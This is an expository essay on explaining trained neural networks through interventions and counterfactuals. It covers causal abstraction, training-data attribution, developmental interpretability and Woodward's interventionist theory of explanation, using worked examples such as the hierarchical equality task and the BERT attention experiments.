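# Interventions and counterfactuals as the test of understanding a trained neural network

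## Trained networks, interventions and three kinds of what-if question

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. What it does depends on a large set of adjustable numbers inside it. Engineers write a procedure that finds these numbers from examples, so nobody designs the finished network in detail. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what it would take to explain such a network. Some look to the procedure that produced it, while others ask what the finished network would do if its inputs or inner workings were different. This second approach borrows from the theory of causation, where explaining an outcome means being able to say what would have happened in other circumstances. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual.

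### Weights, activations and training

A useful example is a small task in which a person sees two pairs of objects and says whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), because both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), because neither pair matches. The answer is no for (A, B, C, C), because only one pair matches. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality because it involves a relation between relations, and they have used it since the 1980s to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. In the numerical version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the whole input is sixteen numbers. Two objects are equal only if all four numbers match.

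Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained several networks on the task. In one of them, each object is a list of ten numbers, so an input of four objects has forty. Each of the 100 units in the first layer multiplies every input number by its own weight for that number, sums the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (ReLU). The results are the layer's activations. A second layer of 100 units does the same to the first layer's activations, and a last step converts the second layer's activations into two probabilities, one for yes and one for no. The activations change from input to input, while the weights stay fixed. Training adjusts 14,402 numbers in this network, counting both weights and constants.

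Training starts from random weights. The programmer supplies examples with their correct answers, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct answer. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*: how fast the loss *L* would rise if that one weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope,

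*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. After thousands of such steps the network usually gets the training examples right, and with luck it also gets right examples that it never met in training.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on every input, but may still be unable to explain how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that neuroscientists lack such access to a brain, and that many authors over the decades have argued that even unlimited access would leave us far from an explanation of thought. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had every weight and every operation of an image classifier,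 and still could not say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that a whole language model could be written out as one mathematical function, but that the formula alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

The difficulty is easier to see by contrast with a network that somebody designed. Geiger, Harding and Icard write down a tiny network for hierarchical equality in which each object is a single number. The first unit of its first layer has weight +1 on the first object and −1 on the second, and the second unit has those weights reversed. After the ReLU step, both activations are zero exactly when the two objects match, which a reader can see at a glance. Nothing in gradient descent favors weights this tidy, and in practice it tends to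 spread one piece of information over many units and to use one unit for several pieces.

It is less clear how serious the difficulty is and whether it will last. Lillicrap and Kording were reporting what they and their colleagues felt they could understand in 2019, which is evidence about the field at that time, not proof that nobody can do better. Researchers at OpenAI have since trained language models in which most of the weights are zero and picked out small circuits that people can follow. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) opens by conceding that "we still understand very little" about how neural networks work, and it reports trouble keeping the circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to the fact that engineers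 design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

### Causal models and interventions

To say what would happen if part of a system were different, we need a description that divides the system into parts, such as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents are inputs. To run the model, we start from the inputs and work forward until every variable has a value.

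Geiger, Harding and Icard give a causal model that solves hierarchical equality with three logic gates. For simplicity each object is now a 0 or a 1. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4. Gate B1 takes the value 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B2 does the same for A3 and A4. Gate C does the same for B1 and B2, and its value is the circuit's answer. (Engineers call a gate of this type an XNOR gate.)

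An intervention overrides a mechanism. To force B2 to 1, we replace the rule that makes B2 depend on A3 and A4 with the constant 1 and leave every other rule unchanged. We then run the altered model to see the effects. The philosopher James Woodward adds further conditions for what counts as an intervention, chiefly that it must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets.

| A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C | C when B2 is forced to 1 |
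|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With B2 fixed at 1, the last column is a copy of B1, so the circuit's output now shows whether the first pair of objects matches, regardless of the second pair. In the first and third rows the intervention makes no difference, because B2 would have been 1 anyway. A test on a single input can therefore easily miss what a part does.

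A neural network is also a causal model, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates this by writing a network and an algorithm for this same task in one notation. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and output, and its mechanisms are the weights together with the ReLU step, so one can intervene on it in the same way. When the tiny hand-built network is given four identical objects, (0, 0, 0, 0), all its activations are zero and it answers yes. If we force the first activation to 1 and let the rest of the arithmetic run, the answer flips to no, although all four objects are still identical. We chose 1 because that activation would have been 1 on the input (1, 0, 0, 0). Researchers often choose values this way, by copying activations from a run on another input, and call the operation an interchange intervention. One can also change a weight, which alters a mechanism without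 fixing any variable at a constant.

### Training, input and internal counterfactuals

Suppose the trained network with two hidden layers receives (A, A, B, B) and correctly outputs yes. We can then make at least three quite different what-if claims.

An input counterfactual is a claim about what the trained network would output on a different input. For example, if the last object had been C instead of B, the network would have output "no". We can check this by running the network again with C in the last place.

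An internal counterfactual concerns what the trained network would output if someone changed its activations or weights. For example, if someone had set the first activation in the first layer to zero while the network was processing (A, A, B, B), the output would still have been yes. Checking this requires access to the network's internals, but the network and the input stay the same.

A training counterfactual concerns what network would have resulted if the training had been different. For example, one might claim that with one hidden layer instead of two, 20,000 training examples would not have been enough to produce a network that solves the task. Checking this claim requires training another network rather than examining the finished one.

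Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues trained other networks, so there are measurements for claims of this last sort. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to solve the task, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. A third design reused a network that had already learned to compare two objects, applying it once to each pair and once more to the two results. It scored above chance on hierarchical equality with no examples of that task, and came close to perfect within 2,000. Similarly, in a 1997 experiment, only chimpanzees that had first practised simple same-or-different judgements could do the hierarchical task. The network figures come from the best settings found in a wide search. The third design also differs from the second in its wiring and input size, so prior training alone does not explain the drop from 20,000 to 2,000.

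Someone who knew all these figures would still not know what happens on (A, A, B, B) when the first activation is set to zero. Nor could they work out how many examples a shallower network would have needed from a perfect understanding of what every unit does in the finished one.

Input and internal counterfactuals are closer to each other, but a full set of input counterfactuals does not settle the internal ones. A second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows this. Its gate D1 compares the first pair, exactly as B1 does, but its gate D2 computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2. The two circuits agree on all sixteen possible inputs, so no experiment that varies only the inputs could tell them apart. Yet on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), forcing B1 to 0 changes the first circuit's answer from 1 to 0, while forcing D1 to 0 in the second circuit changes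 nothing, because nothing downstream depends on D1. Knowing all the mechanisms does settle the input counterfactuals, since anyone who knows them can run them on any input.

Research practice follows roughly the same divisions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort methods for explaining a network's output by what they vary. Some vary the features of the input, for instance by covering part of a photograph with a grey square. Others vary the training data. The most direct of these removes one example, retrains the network and compares the results, which requires a new training run for every example. A third group varies the network's internal components. Separate communities developed the three groups of methods, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods share most of their mathematics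 and that the communities should learn from one another. They may well be right about technique, but the answers are not interchangeable, because an estimate of how much a training example mattered does not directly identify the activations the result depends on.

The term "counterfactual explanation" can mislead because much of machine learning uses it only for changes to the input. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines it as a minimally altered version of the input that gets a different prediction. This definition covers input counterfactuals but not the other two kinds.

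### The training recipe and the full training record

"How a network was trained" can also refer to either the training recipe or the full training record. The recipe is the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the source of data. Lillicrap and Kording observe that published descriptions of famous networks consist of roughly this information, and that it fits into a few pages of code. For the equality network, the recipe would include two layers of 100 units, the loss, gradient descent, and a supply of random vectors arranged into pairs. The full training record adds everything else that affects the outcome, including the exact vectors, their order, the random seed that fixed the starting weights, and all remaining settings. With the record, one could in principle repeat the training and arrive at the same weights, whereas the recipe alone can produce many different networks.

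The difference can show up in behaviour. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues consider a scheme in which every object has its own position in the input list, with a 1 there and zeros everywhere else. If an object never occurs in training, its position always holds zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights attached to that position is always zero, and those weights keep their random starting values. When the object first appears in a test, the output depends on these untrained weights. Two people could therefore follow the same recipe with different seeds and get opposite answers. The recipe alone isn't enough to predict which answer each will get, but the record is, because it contains the seed.

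But to get an answer from the record, one would have to rerun the training, recover the weights, present the new object and read the output. This procedure can answer every input counterfactual and every internal counterfactual about the network, but it leaves one with the same 14,402 numbers, which are as hard to understand as before. Lillicrap and Kording think that for now the recipe offers the better understanding. Woodward's account of explanation focuses on what would change under interventions. On the causal abstraction view, a simple model such as the three-gate circuit explains a network only if it predicts how the network responds when someone alters its activations. Some researchers would settle for correct predictions on new inputs. These views disagree about which of the three kinds of counterfactual an explanation of the finished network must support.

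## The view that a network is best explained by how it was trained

The main argument for explaining a network by its training is that the training recipe is short, while nobody has found a short description of the millions of weights it produces. Lillicrap and Kording hold that a description must be compact to give anyone a meaningful understanding, so they ask how far one can compress what a trained network has learned.

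There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has about 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably likely games. Nobody has a similar list of rules for Go, and people who tried to reduce good play to a book of instructions have mostly failed. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good Go have a long tail, meaning that whichever few rules a player already knows, the remaining ones would still improve their play a good deal. A network that plays Go well must hold much of this tail in its weights, so the weights have no short summary if the tail has none.

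Networks that deal with everyday things are in the same position, because most facts about the world do not follow from anything simpler. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and in a famous song they are red. People have to learn each of these facts separately. Researchers who tried to shrink image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

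Lillicrap and Kording accept the objection that the training code is short only because it leaves out the training data, which are as long and shapeless as the weights. Someone could describe every training image to a friend, and the friend would still not grasp the collection as a whole. They claim to understand only the process that turns the data into a network.

Another objection is that temperature and pressure describe a gas well although nobody tracks its atoms, so a few well-chosen quantities might also describe a brain or a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects from as far back as birth. This is a good reason to doubt that a short description could reproduce everything a large network does, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could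 answer a narrower question. The three-gate circuit for hierarchical equality is short, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model may predict something as simple as eye movements. They also think that someone may one day find a compact description of an image classifier, or prove that none exists.

They also argue that knowing the learning rule, architecture and loss is "far more useful for future alterations and interventions" than having the weights. An engineer who wants a network to sort X-rays instead of cats and dogs can keep most of the training setup and change the data. The old weights alone would be little help to someone who didn't know how training works.

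The view that a network is best explained by how it was trained is a claim about which interventions matter. Like its rivals, it judges an explanation by whether people can use it to decide what to change to get a different result, but it differs from them on what should be changed. Lillicrap and Kording have in mind changes to how the next network is trained, rather than to the activations of the finished one.

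*A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the brain, proposing that neuroscientists pay more attention to the brain's objective functions, learning rules and architectures.

Andrew Saxe, a co-author of that paper, was more sceptical a year later. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) complained that the framework offers "only the scantiest roadmap". They argued that if the computations emerge from blind optimisation, researchers can form hypotheses only about design choices, and have few principles for making those choices or working out their effects.

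Saxe and colleagues see more promise in networks simple enough to analyze exactly. Without the ReLU step, one can sometimes write down how every weight will change throughout training. Theorists have used such solutions to explain why learning often comes in sudden stages, and why a network learns to separate animals from plants before it makes finer distinctions. Here the recipe explains the result, because one can derive the result from it. But a network without the ReLU step can only add and scale its inputs, so it could not do even the hierarchical equality task.

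### Leftovers from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, draws an analogy with evolutionary biology. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she recalls that Europeans long believed a nesting bird was honoured to receive a cuckoo's egg, because it fed the cuckoo chick so devotedly. This explanation fitted everything they could see, and only the evolutionary history of the two species shows that the cuckoo is tricking the other bird. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at finished networks risk giving explanations that fit their observations but are wrong in the same way.

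Some structures in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having been useful only early in training. Others may be side effects that were never useful. Saphra gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). In some image classifiers, single neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The classifiers performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons seem necessary in the finished network.

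Saphra doesn't trust a test that only switches the neuron off in the finished network and checks what breaks, because the neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network. Suppose one part produces a signal that is no longer useful and another part cancels it. If we remove the first part, the second has nothing to cancel and disturbs everything downstream. The network then fails, so the first part looks essential even though it is useless.

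She distinguishes how a network works from why it works that way, much as biologists distinguish a trait's mechanism from its origin. She writes in The Gradient that causal claims still need interventions, and that a finished network is enough to establish simple facts, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She advises repeating any analysis on copies of the network saved at several points in training.

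The example of the selective neurons is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that a classifier trained without them would have been better, but one that was trained with them may still rely on them.

### Suppressing a structure while a network learns

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran this sort of experiment on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT contains attention heads, which determine how much information each word's position takes from every other position. Some heads come to specialise in a grammatical relation. In one such head, for example, a verb's position might draw mostly on its object. Earlier research had found that removing these heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. Saphra, a co-author, and her colleagues regarded this as weak evidence that the model needs them for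 grammar.

They began by watching. In all three training runs, which differed in their random seeds, the specialised heads appeared within a brief window, and the model's grammar improved abruptly soon afterwards. To find out whether the grammar depended on the heads, they added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>words</sub> + *λ* · (attention between grammatically related words).

*L*<sub>words</sub> is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. Gradient descent pushes the heads away from grammatical partners when *λ* is positive and towards them when it is negative. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 training steps. BLiMP tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair, so guessing scores 0.5. GLUE is a set of language tasks, and the model gets some further training on them before it is tested.

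| Grammatical attention during training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention throughout training, the model became worse at grammar. Promoting it throughout made the model worse at almost everything else. Suppressing it only briefly at the start gave the best loss, although that advantage stopped being significant with longer training. The researchers suggest that grammatical attention is an easy early solution that crowds out another useful one. If they suppressed it for too long, its usual sudden rise never came, and the worst models were those in which they stopped the suppression while the alternative was developing.

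No experiment on a finished BERT could have produced the last row of the table. Still, the paper's conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is a bit strong. A model without it still scored 0.67, well above guessing, and the paper acknowledges that the model eventually represents some of the grammar in other ways. The added term also discourages every head from using grammatically related words, which are often the most informative words in the sentence, so some of the loss in grammatical ability may come from missing information rather than a lack of specialized heads.

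### How an influence estimate answers a training counterfactual

Most training counterfactuals that people care about concern data, such as whether a model would still have given a particular answer if it had never seen a certain document. Training-data attribution tries to estimate this without retraining the model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) sets out the reasoning clearly.

1. Give each training example *i* a number *c<sub>i</sub>* for how much it counts. In the actual training every *c<sub>i</sub>* was 1. Setting one to 0 removes that example.
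2. Choose a measurement of the finished network, such as its loss on one test sentence. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any measurement that changes smoothly with the weights, so it could also be a broader behaviour.
3. Treat training and measurement together as one function *f*, which takes all the *c<sub>i</sub>* and returns the measurement.
4. Find the slope ∂*f*/∂*c<sub>i</sub>* at the actual training, where every *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1. This slope is the example's influence.
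5. Extend the slope in a straight line. Removing example *i* lowers *c<sub>i</sub>* by 1, so the predicted change in the measurement is −∂*f*/∂*c<sub>i</sub>*. For a group of examples, add up the predictions.

A small case shows how far off the straight-line estimate can be. Suppose a "network" is a single number, and training sets it to the average of the training examples 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. The slope for the last example is (6 − 3)/3 = 1, so the estimated value without the 6 is 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the removed example was a third of the data. With a thousand examples, the estimated change would be 99.9% of the true one.

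For a real network, step 4 is the hard part. The classic shortcut uses only the finished weights. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it for a training example *z* and a test example *z′* as

*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

The last factor is the slope of the loss on *z*, which gives the direction in which the weights would start to move if *z* were removed from training. *H* is the curvature of the average training loss, and multiplying the slope by its inverse gives the resulting shift in the weights. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the loss on *z′*, up to a constant. A positive result means that the network would have done worse on *z′* without *z*. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually break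 both assumptions, and the common fixes change what the formula measures.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead compute the slope through every step of the training run. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B during fine-tuning on instructions, where existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such computation yields predictions for every possible subset of the data.

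These results are impressive, but they come with two conditions. First, training must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have small and regular effects on the slopes. Many standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this condition. Second, the headline results concern small random removals. A straight-line approximation that works for removing a random 1% of the data may not work for removing everything written in French.

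The method also predicts how one particular network would have turned out, with its random seed and data order held fixed. If the seed can vary, one can predict only the average over many networks. This is a problem for the argument from compressibility. Lillicrap and Kording find the short recipe understandable, but near-exact predictions about one network require the full training record, which is no shorter than the weights.

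### Do the influential examples explain anything?

Even the averages take many training runs to check. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 runs to test the effect of removing single examples from a small GPT-2 model's training set, which had only 1,024 text sequences. Each of 50 random seeds had one run on the full set and 50 runs that each left out one example. Researchers therefore often use a test that needs less computation, checking whether a method ranks the documents that state a fact above the rest. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), an ordinary keyword search beats the gradient-based methods on some of these benchmarks and loses on others.

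Sindlinger and colleagues combined ranking with retraining. They removed every training sentence with a particular property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself", trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test sentences that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. Then they tested whether three influence methods would pick out the removed sentences. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant, but they did not always have the property. How often they did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method.

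This may not be a flaw in the methods. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models never saw phrases like "a beautiful five days" and still learned to accept them, apparently from related constructions, though they also note a later experiment in which models failed to learn from such indirect evidence. A training sentence can therefore matter a great deal without resembling what it helped to teach. Predicting the outcome of retraining is the better test, since that is the counterfactual an influence score is supposed to estimate. But even accurate scores may not show what the network learned from each example. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, and warns that the examples that mattered most in the past need not be the best ones to train on next.

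### Changing the data to change what forms inside

Developmental interpretability, which Kendiukhov (2025) reviews for language models, connects training to the structures inside a network, whereas an influence score usually connects data to outputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want a science that lets researchers predict results from early signs in training, intervene when training goes wrong and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties. They say that researchers can already predict a model's loss routinely, and that the challenge is to do the same for its abilities and biases.

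One tool for this is the susceptibility, a term from physics. As *Structural Inference* (2025) defines it, it measures how some property of the network would respond to a small shift in the data. The property might be how freely one attention head's weights can vary without raising the loss. In place of a single network, the theory takes an average over many possible settings of the weights, with more weight on settings that fit the data well. If *χ* is the table of susceptibilities, a small change d*h* in the data changes the internal properties by

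d*μ* = *χ* d*h*.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this equation in reverse, choosing the internal change they want and solving for the data that should produce it. They tried it first on a language model with 3 million weights and sixteen attention heads. Some of the heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the model is more likely to predict "cat" after a second "the". They used the susceptibilities to identify the words in the training text most closely tied to this circuit. The circuit hardly formed when those words were given no weight in training, and it formed sooner and more strongly when they were given two or four times their normal weight. One could have guessed this result, since the words were mostly in repeated phrases.

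The result of their test with parentheses is harder to predict. A network must classify strings such as (()()) as properly nested or not. The training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of both brackets but in the wrong order, so a network can get every training example right just by counting. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it uses, because a network that counts accepts them all. On these strings, 100 networks trained on the original data scored 0.310 on average, and most of them counted.

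In the theory, each solution has a local learning coefficient *λ*, which is low when many changes to the weights barely change the loss. If solutions A and B fit *n* examples equally well, the log odds of A over B are roughly (*λ*<sub>B</sub> − *λ*<sub>A</sub>) log *n*, so the solution with the lower coefficient should be more common. This result is about ideal Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that gradient descent behaves similarly.

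Wang and Murfet added strings that would be properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. This should have raised the coefficient for nesting without changing the one for counting, and measurements confirmed that it did. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, with an average score of 0.004. Then they added strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, which should have made counting harder. The average score rose to 0.497, as they had hoped, but not for the reason they had predicted. The coefficient for counting fell instead of rising, and the coefficient for nesting fell even more. They suspect that the change in the data was too large for an equation that describes small changes.

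So the theory predicted the direction of both shifts but the mechanism of only one. Its predictions also depended on more than the training history. To find out which strings would favour which rule, Wang and Murfet sorted 30 finished networks by how they answered the strings left out of training, then took measurements on them.

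## Woodward's view: an explanation says what would change under intervention

Wang and Murfet could push networks towards one rule or another by changing the training data, but they had to test the trained networks to find out which rule each had learned. The philosopher James Woodward has a general account of what such a test must show to explain anything. He developed it for physics, biology and economics in a series of papers and the book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Other philosophers now apply it to neural networks.

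On this account, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law implies that the strength of the field is

*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*<sub>0</sub>*r*),

where *λ* is the charge per metre of wire, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The formula gives the actual strength of the field, but it also shows that the field would double with twice the charge and halve at twice the distance. With the same law, one can work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a circle. One can also see what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward holds that an explanation must answer a range of such questions, and that answering them is enough.

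Woodward developed this view against Carl Hempel's claim that we explain an event by deriving it from a law of nature and the starting conditions. Wesley Salmon had described a problem case for Hempel. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not get pregnant. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, says that this derivation fails to explain the outcome because Jones would not get pregnant without the pills either. The derivation therefore does not show when the outcome would have been different.

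### A true regularity that explains nothing

Suppose air pressure is the only cause of both storms and barometer readings. The pressure is low on 30 days out of 100, and on each of those days the barometer reads low and a storm comes. On the other 70 days the barometer reads high and there is no storm. A storm therefore comes whenever the reading is low, and anyone who knows this can predict storms perfectly.

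Now suppose someone sets the dial to a low or high reading at random each day and nails it in place. Over the next 100 days, the reading is low on about 50. Storms still come on the 30 days when the pressure is low, but the reading is low on only about 15 of those. The regularity no longer holds when someone sets the reading directly, so Woodward concludes that the reading never explained the storms.

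The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P* of a gas to its volume *V*, its temperature *T* and the amount of gas *n*, with *R* a constant. Heating a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 360 kelvin raises its pressure by a fifth, as the law predicts. The relationship still holds when someone changes the temperature, so the temperature can explain the pressure.

In Geiger, Harding and Icard's second circuit, the gate D1 compares the first pair of objects but doesn't affect the output, so it is like the barometer. Still, on all sixteen inputs, the output is 1 exactly when D1 is 1 and the second pair matches, or D1 is 0 and the second pair doesn't match. On (0, 0, 0, 0), for example, D1 is 1, the second pair matches and the output is 1. If we force D1 to 0 on this input, the regularity predicts that the output will change to 0, but it stays 1.

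### What counts as an intervention

In the barometer example, the random number generator and the nail matter because other ways of changing the reading would give the wrong result. If someone lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm would follow, even though the reading doesn't cause storms. Woodward therefore sets four conditions on an intervention, which he illustrates with a drug trial. In the trained equality network with two hidden layers, a researcher can test whether one activation in the first layer affects the answer by running the network and overwriting that activation partway through.

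An intervention must change the variable from the value it would otherwise have had, and nothing else may be responsible for the change. Overwriting the activation with zero meets this condition if the activation would have been 0.7, but not if the ReLU had already made it zero. Woodward also requires that the same individual could have either value. He suspects that we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout. If so, nobody can intervene on whether an animal is a raven or a trout. It seems to follow that nobody can intervene on what data a finished network was trained on. One can intervene on a training run, but the result is a different network.

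The hypothesis under test must also predict that the change will affect the outcome. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network answers yes only when the activation is below 0.5. Moving the activation from 0.1 to 0.2 would not test this, but moving it to 0.9 would. Woodward added this condition in 2000. He applies it to the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. Adding a penny tests this claim, while adding another dime does not. The claim fails the test because the penny does not become a dime.

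The intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because knowing they are getting the drug makes them hopeful. Changing the first object in the network's input also breaks it, because this changes many other activations that affect the answer. Overwriting the single activation avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues' experiment on BERT may also break this condition, because their extra loss term affected every head, not only the specialised ones.

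Finally, the intervention must not be correlated with other causes of the outcome. If the healthier patients get the drug, they may recover more often even if the drug does nothing. A researcher might overwrite the activation only on inputs where the second pair of objects differs, and compare the answers with those on all other inputs. The answers could then differ because of the second pair rather than the overwriting. This is easy to avoid with a network because the researcher can run the same input twice, with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

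None of these conditions requires a person to act, so a natural event can be an intervention. Marcellesi (2016) stresses in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy* that Woodward's interventions are physical events, such as flipping a switch, whereas those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl are changes to a formal model of a system. The difference is small in a neural network, because the computer carries out the formal model's equations.

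### Explaining without laws

Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it would still hold when other things change. Almost any generalization holds under some changes. For example, "all the coins in Clinton's pocket are dimes" would still be true if Mars were in a different position. A generalization can explain something only if it relates changes in one variable to changes in another and still holds under at least some interventions on those variables.

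Some laws of nature fail this test. For example, no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. Woodward denies that this law explains why a particular object stays below the speed of light, because the law does not describe how changing one thing would change another.

Many generalizations that nobody would call laws pass the test. Suppose the height of a plant depends on water and fertilizer according to

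height = *a*<sub>1</sub> · water + *a*<sub>2</sub> · fertilizer + *U*,

where *U* stands for everything else. This will not hold if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Within a normal range, however, it says how much taller the plant would be with a little more water, and Woodward thinks that this is enough to explain its height. He points out that Coulomb's law also breaks down, at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter, so he sees the difference between the two as one of degree.

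This emphasis on intervention also helps to choose between models that fit the same observations. Woodward gives an example with four variables, which we can simplify by leaving out the error terms and choosing some numbers. Suppose *a* and *b* are inputs, and *u* and *v* influence each other:

*u* = *a* + 0.5*v*  and  *v* = *b* + 0.5*u*.

Solving these equations gives a second model, in which *u* and *v* depend only on the inputs:

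*u* = 1.33*a* + 0.67*b*  and  *v* = 0.67*a* + 1.33*b*.

The two models agree on every observation. But if someone raises *u* by 1 from outside, *v* rises by 0.5 under the first model and stays the same under the second.

Woodward also expects a correct model to have parts that someone could change one at a time, as in a machine. Suppose the first model is correct, and someone cuts the influence of *u* on *v*. One number in the first model changes from 0.5 to 0, while all four numbers in the second model change, to 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. Anyone can edit one of a network's weights and leave the others alone, but the parts of a short summary of what the network does may not be independent in this way.

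### Deeper explanations

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road to find out how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The results might be enough to drive the car at a chosen speed, but they would be no use on a hill, in a strong wind or after a change to the engine. Woodward thinks the pedal's position explains the car's speed, but in a shallow way. The engineering principles that describe the engine hold under many more changes, so we can use them to answer many more questions about what would happen.

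Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, develop this into an account of explanatory depth. Roughly, an explanation is deeper if the generalization it uses is invariant under a wider range of interventions. They compare Galileo's law of falling bodies with Newton's laws. Galileo's law says that an object falls *h* = 4.9*t*<sup>2</sup> metres in *t* seconds, so a fall of 4.9 metres takes one second. On Mars the same fall takes about 1.6 seconds. For short falls, Newton's laws give

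*h* = ½ (*GM* / *R*<sup>2</sup>) *t*<sup>2</sup>,

where *M* and *R* are the mass and radius of the planet and *G* is a constant. This works for both planets, because it turns something that Galileo's law takes for granted into variables. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way to make an explanation deeper.

A generalization can also be fragile because its variables are too coarse. The plant equation uses the total water given, but pouring all of it on the last day of the growing season will not make the plant much taller. A better equation would have a separate variable for each week's water. Hitchcock and Woodward also rule out formulas that are right only at scattered values and wrong in between, which they compare to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day.

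They do not think an explanation becomes deeper just because it applies to more things. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. If the descriptions of both circuits held under exactly the same interventions, neither would provide deeper explanations than the other. By this standard, finding the same circuit in ten language models would show that an explanation applies widely, but would not make the explanation of any one model deeper.

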